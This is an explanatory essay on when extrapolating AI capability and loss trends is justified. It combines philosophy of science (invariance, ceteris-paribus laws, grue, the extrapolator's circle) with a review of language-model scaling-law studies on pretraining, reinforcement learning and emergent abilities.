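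The right-hand column describes an arrangement that nobody designed or can isolate. Cartwright, in *Introduction*, a short summary of the book from which the chapter comes, warns that imperfectly shielded machines "give rise to shaky regularities". The parts have also changed. Reasoning models added a new way of turning compute into ability, so a line fitted to data from 2019 to 2026 covers at least two versions of the machine.

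A poorly shielded regularity can still be useful, however. Pemberton and Cartwright imagine a machine that throws cricket balls over the boundary for catching practice. Wind, rain and insects alter every ball's path, but the ball still clears the boundary unless something drastic happens, such as a collision with a pigeon or a nearby explosion. The capability trend has continued through seven years of ordinary disturbances. This is evidence that shocks of the same size and type will not stop it, but almost no evidence about the effect of much larger ones.

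### How far a relationship holds

The philosopher James Woodward asks how invariant a relationship is, which is a matter of degree, rather than whether it is a law. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) defines a relationship as invariant if it would continue to hold as other things change, and its range of invariance as the set of changes under which it would hold.

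Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relationship between how far the driver presses the gas pedal and the car's top speed. A driver can use this relationship to control the car, but it fails on a hill, in a headwind or with dirty spark plugs, and it breaks down if the driver presses the pedal hard enough. The principles of thermodynamics and engineering that explain the engine hold in all these cases. Woodward would therefore call them more invariant than the pedal rule, though the rule is not accidental.

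A relationship that holds through changes counts for little unless those changes could have disrupted it. In Woodward's example, all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 were dimes, and this would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else. A causal relationship, unlike an accidental one, survives interventions, which are changes to one variable that could affect the other only through the first. Putting a penny in Clinton's pocket would not turn it into a dime. Similarly, a falling barometer reliably precedes a storm because low air pressure produces both, but nailing the needle at "low" will not bring rain.

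Developers can change the amount of compute, and loss responds, so the scaling law passes Woodward's test over the range they have tried. The calendar trend is more like the barometer, because models improve through spending, research and chip production, which have grown over time, and not because the date changes. People can still forecast with a barometer as long as air pressure drives both the needle and the weather. Similarly, the calendar trend may be a good guide to what will happen if current conditions continue. But a government that wants to know what would happen if it capped training compute needs an estimate of how ability responds to compute, which the calendar trend does not provide.

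Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, adds that how far a relationship has to hold depends on what people use it for. According to Boyle's law, a gas's pressure times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. Scientists could use the law long before they knew everything that makes gases depart from it, because the unknown effects were too small to spoil their results.

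Lange uses stability to separate laws from accidents. A set of claims is stable if all of them would still hold under any supposition consistent with the whole set. Accidents fail this test. For example, take a set that includes "all the wires on this table are copper" but not "all the pears on that tree are ripe", and suppose that either some wire were not copper or some pear were not ripe. This supposition is consistent with the set because the exception could be a pear. But it could also be a wire, so the claim about the wires might not still hold.

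For sciences less exact than physics, Lange limits the test to suppositions that the field cares about. Ecologists have proposed that the number of species S on an island of area A follows the power law S = cA^z, where the constants c and z depend on the type of animal and the group of islands. With z at 0.3, an island ten times larger has about twice as many species. A small island close to the mainland may have more species than a large one farther out, but the qualifier "other things being equal" allows for this. The relationship would also fail if Earth had no magnetic field and cosmic rays had prevented life, but island ecologists have no reason to care about that. Lange leaves open whether the relationship is reliable enough to be a law, because there may be too many influences of similar size.

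The same reasoning applies to AI trends. An extrapolation that treats chip embargoes as outside the subject may be good enough for someone who is curious about the trend, but not for a government considering an embargo.

### Beyond the tested range

Interpolation means estimating a value between observed points, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. Woodward's account suggests that changes in background conditions matter as well as distance along the horizontal axis. Suppose Haavelmo's driver has tried pressing the pedal by one to five centimeters on a flat road. Predicting the effect of pressing it three and a half centimeters on the same road is interpolation. Predicting the effect of the same press on a steep hill is effectively extrapolation, because a background condition has changed even though the pedal distance is within the tested range. For the same reason, the result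 of a medium-sized training run on an untested mixture of data can be riskier to predict than that of a somewhat larger run on the usual mixture.

Data from inside the range may give no warning of where the range ends. Woodward compares the ideal gas law with van der Waals's more accurate equation, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

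Here P is the pressure, V the volume of one mole of gas, T the temperature and R a constant, while a and b differ from gas to gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 350 kelvin (77 °C) in a 30-liter container, the two equations give pressures within 0.3% of each other. In a quarter-liter container, the ideal gas law gives 116 bar and van der Waals's equation gives 82 bar. An experimenter who had worked only with large containers would have found that the ideal gas law fit almost perfectly. Anyone who knew that molecules take up room and attract one another could have predicted, without compressing the gas, that the law would fail at small volumes.

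Cartwright draws a strict conclusion from cases like this. In *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, she was willing to generalize to models that have proven to work and called anything broader "a kind of leap of faith". Taken literally, this would rule out every forecast about models larger than any yet trained. Woodward's degrees of invariance are more helpful here, because a forecaster can have better or worse reasons to think that a relationship holds a little beyond the tested range.

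### Why the data cannot choose the curve

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". On one common definition, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the question of why the evidence should support "green" and not "grue". His answer was that people have long made successful predictions with words like "green" and none with "grue".

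Huegerich's *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods* (2025) offers another answer. A student weighs a dumbbell eight times and gets 3.0 pounds each time. Countless curves fit those eight readings but vary wildly between them. The scale can show about a hundred different values, so for every such curve that predicts the ninth reading correctly, about 99 get it wrong. Predicting unused data is therefore a much harder test than fitting data afterwards. A grue-like rival hypothesis, that the dumbbell weighs "thrine" pounds, meaning 3 before 11 p.m. and 9 after that, passes every test before 11 p.m. Huegerich replies that the part about 11 p.m. played no role in those predictions, so it deserves no credit for their success.

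This disposes of a forecaster who says, for no particular reason, that the time horizon will double every seven months until March 2028 and then stop. It does not dispose of the S-curve. The equation for an animal population in a limited habitat, which Fenton-Glynn discussed, produces one. The population first grows almost exponentially and then levels off at a ceiling K. If x is what pure exponential growth would have given by a certain date, the S-curve gives

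x / (1 + x/K)

| Doublings so far | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |

An analyst with a handful of measurements, each uncertain by 20%, could not reliably tell these curves apart during the first six doublings. Holding back some measurements as a test would not help, since all three curves would pass. The lower S-curve begins to stand out after eight doublings, and if it is the true curve, the exponential forecast is five times too high after twelve. The higher S-curve takes longer to distinguish. Huegerich's reply does not exclude the ceiling because, unlike the 11 p.m. clause, the ceiling affects all of the S-curve's predictions, if only slightly at first. Goodman's answer does not help either, because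 people have made many successful predictions with both exponentials and S-curves.

Huegerich accepts that equally successful methods may still make different predictions, and recommends caution when they do. Knowledge from outside the series can settle the matter sooner. For example, an ecologist can measure how much food the habitat supplies and estimate the carrying capacity, K, while the population is still small. The maxim "every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve" is no substitute for such knowledge because, even if it is true, a forecaster cannot use it to work out whether the ceiling is two doublings away or twenty.

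### The extrapolator's circle

So forecasters need to know something about the place or time they are forecasting, but they usually extrapolate because they can't study it directly. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Suppose researchers want to know whether a substance causes cancer in people but can experiment only on rats. The rats are a good guide if they resemble people in the respects that matter. But to establish that, the researchers seem to need to know already how the substance acts in people, in which case they would not need the rats.

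Trott objects to assuming that results carry over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Under that rule, extrapolation is easiest for the people who know least, because they are aware of the fewest differences.

Steel's solution is to compare the mechanisms step by step, where researchers can observe them. Aflatoxins, poisons made by molds, cause cancer in rats but had no such effect in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but the experiment that would prove the cause would be unethical. Researchers therefore compared how mice, rats and humans metabolize the poison. The first stage is similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rat liver cells, what remains attaches to DNA, and a characteristic mutation becomes unusually frequent. The same mutation appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers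 concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were, without having followed the whole process in a living person.

The method saves work because early differences often show up in later steps. If any difference in the first three steps must alter the fourth, checking the fourth is enough. Forecasters can rarely use this shortcut, because the later steps of a future process haven't happened yet. They can check early steps, such as whether companies have ordered the chips for 2028, but the models trained on those chips could still disappoint. A developer partway through a large training run is better placed, because it can compare the loss so far with the loss predicted from smaller runs.

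A process can also change because of its own success. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone was better off. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to replant, so they rented machines instead of hiring workers, and poorer villagers lost wages. The early gains were misleading because the project had altered the relationships that produced them. AI development could change in a similar way. As models take over more of the research behind their successors, the parts of the loop in the right-hand column of the first table will change, and progress could become faster or slower than the old trend.

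### Lower loss and new abilities

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate a weak claim, that loss falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. The weak claim would be falsified if, for example, loss stopped falling as compute grew, but they find it uninteresting on its own because people care about lower loss only for the abilities they expect it to bring. They argue that the strong claim is unfalsifiable because it does not specify which abilities will emerge or when. If a larger model has no new abilities, defenders of the claim can always wait for the next model.

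The weak claim is harder to refute than this suggests. In the early experiments that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite, the exponent b ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, so ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by anywhere from 15% to 55%. Very different results are therefore compatible with some power law, and a forecaster who may refit the constants after every run can fit a mild slowdown without giving up the claim. Anyone can also blame a bad result on poor data or a faulty run. The claim becomes easy to refute once someone fixes the constants and the recipe before the run.

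The strong claim, on the other hand, is easy to repair. An insurer can predict how many of its 10,000 customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a forecaster can predict how much ability a larger model will gain without naming the abilities. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that a model with ten times the compute, built in the same way, gains between 0.28 and 0.46 units on their scale. A gain of only 0.05 would be evidence against those estimates. The forecaster could also choose 50 tasks that every current model fails and predict that the next model will complete at least 20. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right about the vague version of the claim, and they themselves recommend that researchers publish exact predictions in advance.

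One of Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's criticisms helps the forecaster. They cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showing that some sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a ten-word answer earns credit only if every word is right. If a model's chance of getting each word right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1% to 35%. The ability seems to appear suddenly on a chart of perfect answers, but someone tracking the individual words could have predicted it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that tests designed for people measure intelligence in a machine, but a prediction about completing particular tasks does not depend on that.

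New abilities also do not erase what researchers learned before. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a neural network give wrong answers. This weakness persisted when networks began training on large amounts of general data before learning specific tasks, and again when they could learn a new task from a few examples. From around 2016, researchers also found that this general training reduced the number of labeled examples a network needed for a new task. That trend continued through the same changes, but it has a limit because the number of examples cannot fall below zero.

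Biology has more dramatic cases of findings carrying over. From the 1940s, scientists known as the phage group studied viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues thought these too simple to reveal much about other organisms. Work on bacteria and their viruses led to restriction enzymes, which genetic engineering came to depend on, and to an understanding of how cells switch genes on and off. Much of it also applied to humans, who have about 30 trillion cells, while a bacterium has one. This seems unsurprising now, since all known life shares an ancestry, but it was much harder to tell in advance which findings would carry over. For example, someone who had studied only bacteria might have wrongly concluded that humans reproduce by splitting in two.

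These successes suggest that a forecaster should ask what would stop a finding from carrying over, and take the finding seriously if nothing plausible comes to mind. They are weaker support for extending a trend line, because it was mostly the existence of an effect that carried over, such as networks being easy to fool. Extending a capability trend requires the rate to carry over too, and rates are more fragile. Similarly, gene regulation in humans resembles that in bacteria in its general principles but differs in the details.

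### When extending a line is justified

Extrapolating a trend is justified when the forecaster knows roughly what mechanism produces it, has listed the conditions that mechanism needs, and has evidence apart from the trend itself that those conditions will hold at the target. The target should also lie inside the relationship's range of invariance, or not far beyond the part that people have tested.

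A company that has trained twenty models with one recipe, the largest using 100 times as much compute as the smallest, has good reason to extend its curve to predict the loss of a model using ten times as much compute as the largest. Its engineers know the recipe and what it depends on, they can check beforehand that they have enough text of the usual quality, and the new run is one tenfold step beyond the two they have tested. If they planned a run 10,000 times larger, they would know the recipe just as well but be much less sure about the text and about whether the curve holds over that range.

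A forecast of the best models' ability one year ahead can meet most of the conditions too, because companies have already installed or ordered many of the chips and many of the researchers are already at work. A five-year forecast depends on investors paying for chips that nobody has ordered, at levels of spending that no company has tried, and on researchers continuing to find improvements at the same rate. It therefore deserves less confidence, even though both forecasts extend the same line on the chart.

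Even when these standards aren't met, a trend is a sound starting point if nothing better is available, because people have to plan for 2031 whether or not they understand what drives AI progress. Huegerich defends using whatever method has worked so far. A child who has dropped several spoons should expect the next one to fall, even though an adult could one day hand over a spoon tied to a helium balloon. If reliable prediction is possible, a method with a good record has a chance of being reliable, and if it is impossible, nothing is lost by trying. But this argument doesn't justify narrow error bars, and it applies only when no rival method has done equally well, which is never the case on the early part of an S-curve.

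## Training experiments: what the loss curves depend on

Researchers have run controlled experiments on the scaling law for loss since 2020. They learned much of what they know about it by working out why two careful groups had reached different laws.

### Two recipes for the same compute

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text.

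OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) was the first influential study of what loss curves depend on. The researchers trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. On logarithmic axes, the loss fell along nearly straight lines as model size, data or compute grew. They concluded that as compute C grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as only C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each trained on only 300 billion tokens.

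Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the model size at each. The loss traced a valley, because small models could not store enough and large ones saw too little text, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size. They also fitted a formula to their results:

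L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E plays the same role as L₀ in the earlier formula. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. The exponent for model size was 0.49 in the fixed-compute experiments, 0.46 from the formula, and 0.50 from a method based on whole training curves. So model size and training text should grow about equally, each by 3.2 times for ten times the compute.

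They then trained Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Chinchilla used about 190 times as much compute as the largest of the fixed-compute experiments, so this was a demanding out-of-sample test. But it compared only two ways of dividing the same compute between parameters and text. It showed that Gopher was much too large for its data, not that 70 billion parameters was the best size.

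### What the 2020 law left unsaid

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's group had gone wrong by using one learning-rate schedule for every model. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers usually raise it during a short warm-up, then lower it. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* with over 900 training runs. They first imitated the Kaplan group's 2020 set-up closely enough to get a similar exponent, then corrected one thing at a time.

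| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size | Model growth for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 experiments | 0.84 | 6.8× |
| Also count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 | 5.1× |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 4.0× |
| Also match the decay to the length of each run | 0.57 | 3.7× |
| Drop the decay, and choose batch size and learning rate for each model size | 0.50 | 3.1× |

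The decay that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference. The other corrections mattered because the original choices affected small models most. Kaplan's group had not counted the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, so the smallest models were still warming up at their best stopping point and needed extra text to finish the warm-up. The batch size, the amount of text processed between adjustments, was so large that small models received only a few hundred adjustments. These choices made small models seem to need a lot of text, so as compute grew, the need for text seemed to rise slowly and the best model size seemed to rise quickly.

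Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's group had left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. By their formula, these make up 83% of a model with a million other parameters, half of one with ten million, and less than 5% of one with a billion. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. With embeddings left out, the true relationship was not a power law and only looked like one over the sizes that Kaplan's group tested.

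Neither the quality of the fit nor the amount of data revealed the error. A power law explained 99.9% of the variation in Porian and colleagues' flawed imitation and 99.7% in their corrected version. The error was in the smallest runs, and extrapolation carried it up to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. People usually worry instead about what a curve will do beyond its largest run.

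The exponent for loss itself had a similar problem. Kaplan's group reported that loss falls as C^(−0.05), and Hoffmann's that the reducible part falls as C^(−0.178). Pearce and Song traced the difference to the same uncounted parameters and small scales, and to the 2020 formula's lack of a floor such as E. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute under the later law, while halving the whole loss takes about a million times the compute under the earlier one.

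### Where Chinchilla's advice stands in 2026

The finding that model size and training text should grow together has held up over the range that academic groups can afford to test, but the exact numbers have not. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a reanalysis from Epoch AI, found that the published confidence intervals were far too narrow for the number of models DeepMind had trained. For Gopher's compute, its corrected formula recommends about 72 billion parameters, while the original recommends about 40 billion. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that the formula fits the 245 Chinchilla data points worse than statistical methods that assume no particular formula, but that both give much the same optimal split of compute between model size and text.

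*Skaling* (2026) raises a more serious doubt. Using Farseer, a newer collection of training runs, it estimated the best number of tokens per parameter in several ways. The ratio fell as compute grew, whereas the Chinchilla formula kept it nearly flat. At 2 × 10^25 operations, only ten times beyond the data, the Chinchilla formula recommends about 380 tokens per parameter and the alternatives recommend 20 to 40. With that much compute, a developer using 380 tokens per parameter would train a model of about 94 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, while one using 30 would train a model of about 330 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The newer estimates are closer to the discredited 2020 advice, because they favor putting extra compute into model size. They are also extrapolations, and it would take a large training run to settle the matter.

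Commercial developers often depart from the best training recipe on purpose, because a smaller model costs less to run after training. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) puts the best range at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but the company's main runs use 500 to 1,000. Active parameters are the ones the model uses on a given token, and its design leaves most parameters idle at each step. A curve fitted to models at the best ratio will not give the right loss for a model trained this far from it, even if the curve is perfectly accurate at that ratio.

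Microsoft AI also describes how a developer guards against hidden conditions. Engineers train a "ladder" of models of increasing size with the current recipe and fit a scaling law to their losses. They then train a proposed recipe at several sizes and calculate how much compute the current one would have needed to reach the same loss. If it would have needed 30% more, the efficiency gain is 1.3. They test several sizes because the benefits of a new design or dataset often shrink as compute grows. A forecaster who sees a 30% improvement in small models should therefore expect a smaller gain in large ones, unless tests at increasing sizes show that it holds.

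### Why the loss follows a power law

A fitted curve is easier to trust when there is a known reason for its shape. One explanation starts from the data. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, derived power laws for simplified networks from the way that natural data are organized. The argument runs as follows:

1. Text contains patterns of very unequal importance. "Of" often comes before "the" in almost every document, while the conventions of Norwegian tax law help with very few.
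2. If one ranks the patterns, the importance of the k-th falls roughly as k^(−(1+α)), where α is a positive constant.
3. Training picks up the important patterns first, because they reduce the error most.
4. After the model has learned the first n patterns, the remaining loss is the combined importance of all the rest, which is proportional to n^(−α).
5. A larger model that sees more text learns more patterns, so its loss falls as a power law too.

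For example, if α is 0.3, learning ten times as many patterns halves the reducible loss. If that takes ten times the parameters and ten times the text, it takes 100 times the compute. That makes b 0.15, which is fairly close to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.178.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains scaling in a similar way, using separate skills that a network either has or lacks. In this model, the network learns skills in order of how often they are useful, and if those frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss. When the researchers trained a network on an artificial dataset of many small tasks that appeared with power-law frequencies, it learned each task rather abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly because the jumps came at different times. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with sudden changes in what a model can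 do.

If these accounts are right, the slope of the loss curve depends mostly on the data. A different network design may lower the curve, but making it steeper would require data whose patterns are arranged differently. The scaling law would also stop holding if a model learned every pattern in a fixed body of text.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) disagrees about the role of data. On its account the exponents are the same everywhere, and only the coefficients vary:

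reducible loss = c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

The best split of a fixed compute budget makes the two terms equal. Model size then grows as the square root of compute, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). The best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, so a 20% increase in c_D/c_N raises the recommended number by 73%. That would help explain why researchers keep disagreeing about the best ratio while roughly agreeing on the slope. The theory fits both the Chinchilla and the Farseer runs. It fits less well with the early experiments whose exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, though some of those may have had faults like the ones in the 2020 fit.

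If the exponent is universal, cleaner text lowers the loss curve without making it steeper, but if the exponent comes from the data, selecting the right text could also change the slope.

### Changing the data and the arithmetic

In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) tried to change the slope by selecting training data. A random sample becomes wasteful as it grows, since most new examples resemble old ones. They showed mathematically that if one can rank examples by usefulness and keep only the best, error can fall exponentially with the size of the selected dataset instead of as a power law. In experiments with image classifiers, error did fall faster than the usual power law. It was better to keep hard examples when the initial dataset was large and easy ones when it was small. The experiments show that a slope can change, but they used image networks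 of modest size and don't show that anyone has changed it for a large language model. Developers now routinely filter their text heavily.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on limited text that they repeated several times. Up to about four passes, the loss was nearly as low as with the same amount of fresh text. After that, each pass helped less, until extra compute brought almost no improvement. So when text runs short, the loss curve looks normal at first and bends later. In 2026, Microsoft AI reported that text with little new in it hurts larger models more, because they exhaust it sooner. A problem with such text may therefore not show up in a small trial run, even if it would in the full-sized one.

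Another hidden condition is numerical precision, the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number. Chips can use 32, or 16, 8 or fewer to save time and memory. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that a model trained at low precision behaves as if it had fewer parameters. Developers also often reduce precision after training to make a model cheaper to run. This harmed models more if they had trained on more text for their size. Past a certain point, additional training made the reduced-precision model worse, even though it still improved the original. A scaling law fitted to the original model may therefore mispredict the performance of the version customers use.

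Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) wrote down a formula for curves that bend, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. With a single bend it reads

loss = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is compute or data, a is the floor, d is where the curve bends, and f sets how gradual the bend is. The curve's slope is c₀ well before d and c₀ + c₁ well after it. With more factors of the same kind, the formula can fit curves with several bends, including ones that rise for a while before falling again.

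The formula also shows why nobody can guarantee that they will detect a bend in advance. Suppose the slope will fall from 0.1 to 0.05. If the bend is gradual (f = 1), the reducible loss is about 0.5% above the old line when x is a tenth of d, which a careful laboratory might notice. If the bend is sharp (f = 0.1), the reducible loss at that point is less than one part in a trillion above the line. Advance evidence of a sharp bend therefore has to come from outside the curve, for example from a count of the remaining training text.

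### Reinforcement learning has its own curves

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems many times, and training makes the behavior that led to successful attempts more likely. RL produced the reasoning models that have driven much of the progress since 2024, so a forecaster needs to know whether it scales as predictably as pretraining.

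Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large study, using over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialized chip working for an hour). They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at unseen mathematics problems that succeed. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

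R is the pass rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

They fitted this to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the next 50,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the curve up to 45,000. Three runs of one recipe gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02. These predictions are good, but they extend only to two or three times the GPU-hours used for fitting, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

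Different recipes had different ceilings. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer with 32-bit precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The difference came from a tiny mismatch between the chips that generated the answers and those that adjusted the model. In the finished recipe, however, the same change made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. So a recipe that leads after a short run can lose after a long one, and a finding that RL is flattening may be true of only one recipe.

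A straight line against the logarithm of compute is a serious alternative to the levelling curve. Like the exponential and the S-curve, the two are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose a model started at a pass rate of 20%, its ceiling is 60%, B is 1, and it has just reached 40%. After one more doubling of compute, the levelling curve gives 46.7% and the straight line 46.9%. After three doublings, the levelling curve gives 55.6% and the straight line 60.8%, which is above the ceiling.

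Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model, then compared the predictions with results up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Both fitted the early data almost perfectly. When the training problems were all mathematics, later results stayed closer to the straight line. When the mix included programming problems, results levelled off and fell below the line. Predictions were reliable for mathematics tests and for averages over many tests, but much less so for programming and planning. Microsoft AI has reported straight-line gains over thousands of RL steps, so a recipe can stay on the line for a long time, but those gains don't show where its ceiling is.

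If RL only makes a model use its existing strategies more reliably, rather than giving it new abilities, the ceiling depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that RL mostly concentrates the model on some of the strategies it already had. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier answers to the same question, though 16 answers are too few to show that the original model never used it. Compared with the original model, the model after RL usually solved more mathematics problems at the first attempt, but fewer when both had 1,024 attempts at each problem. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, the model after RL did better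 on both measures.

The longest test of extrapolation in RL comes from much simpler systems. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks at Google DeepMind to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted laws to runs of between 10^15 and 10^17 operations and tested them at ten and 100 times the largest. Game scores do not rise steadily as a network learns, so they gave each network an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often its score beat another network's on the same game levels. The rating rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. At 100 times the compute, the predictions were about 80 points too high in both games. A network with the predicted rating would beat the actual one about 61% of the time. That error is modest for a 100-fold extrapolation, although an overestimate in both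 games may be an early sign of a bend in the trend.

Zheng and colleagues also found a reversal within the overall trend. In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14, and won again at 10^15. They think this happened because the agents first improved by fighting enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward, and stopped fighting. While the agents were replacing one skill with the other, the larger network's extra capacity was of little use, and the smaller network could practice more for the same compute. Someone with data from only the two lower budgets might have concluded that larger networks no longer helped. Zheng and colleagues doubt that any single scaling law covers all RL tasks, because the curve depends on what the task rewards.

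### Predicting ability from small models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a power law fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fitted curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI had worked on training methods that behave the same way at every scale. In Cartwright's terms, it had built a machine with good shielding. The company published almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, however, so outsiders cannot tell which conditions the prediction's success depended on.

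OpenAI also predicted how many of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It recorded the predictions before training finished. They were accurate for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI had excluded the 15 hardest problems because small models almost never solved them, which left no pass rate to extrapolate. The result therefore supports the method only for problems that small models sometimes solve.

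The trend reversed on one test, "hindsight neglect," in which a model judges whether a bet was a sensible decision after being told how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on it, up to and including GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 did well. A forecaster extending the trend would have predicted a further decline.

Those predictions concerned pretraining, but today's models owe much of their ability to RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how the two stages connect in chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with lower loss after pretraining solved more puzzles after RL. Ranking the models by loss and by puzzles solved gave similar orders, with a correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amounts of RL compute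 and 0.99 at the largest. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL, except on easy puzzles, where strong models were already close to full marks. A language model trained on mathematical text showed similar patterns.

The chess models were all trained with one recipe, which is the most favorable case for extrapolation. Forecasters need new evidence when the family of models changes, as the late-2026 gap between OpenAI's perplexity data and the ability indexes illustrates.

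### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects examples of "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On some tasks, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, so better data or training can evidently substitute for size.

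The earlier point about all-or-nothing scoring comes from a reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for getting some digits right, its arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size. When they added many more test questions, small models got more of them exactly right than guessing would explain, so the earlier scores of zero came partly from tests too short to detect a rare success.

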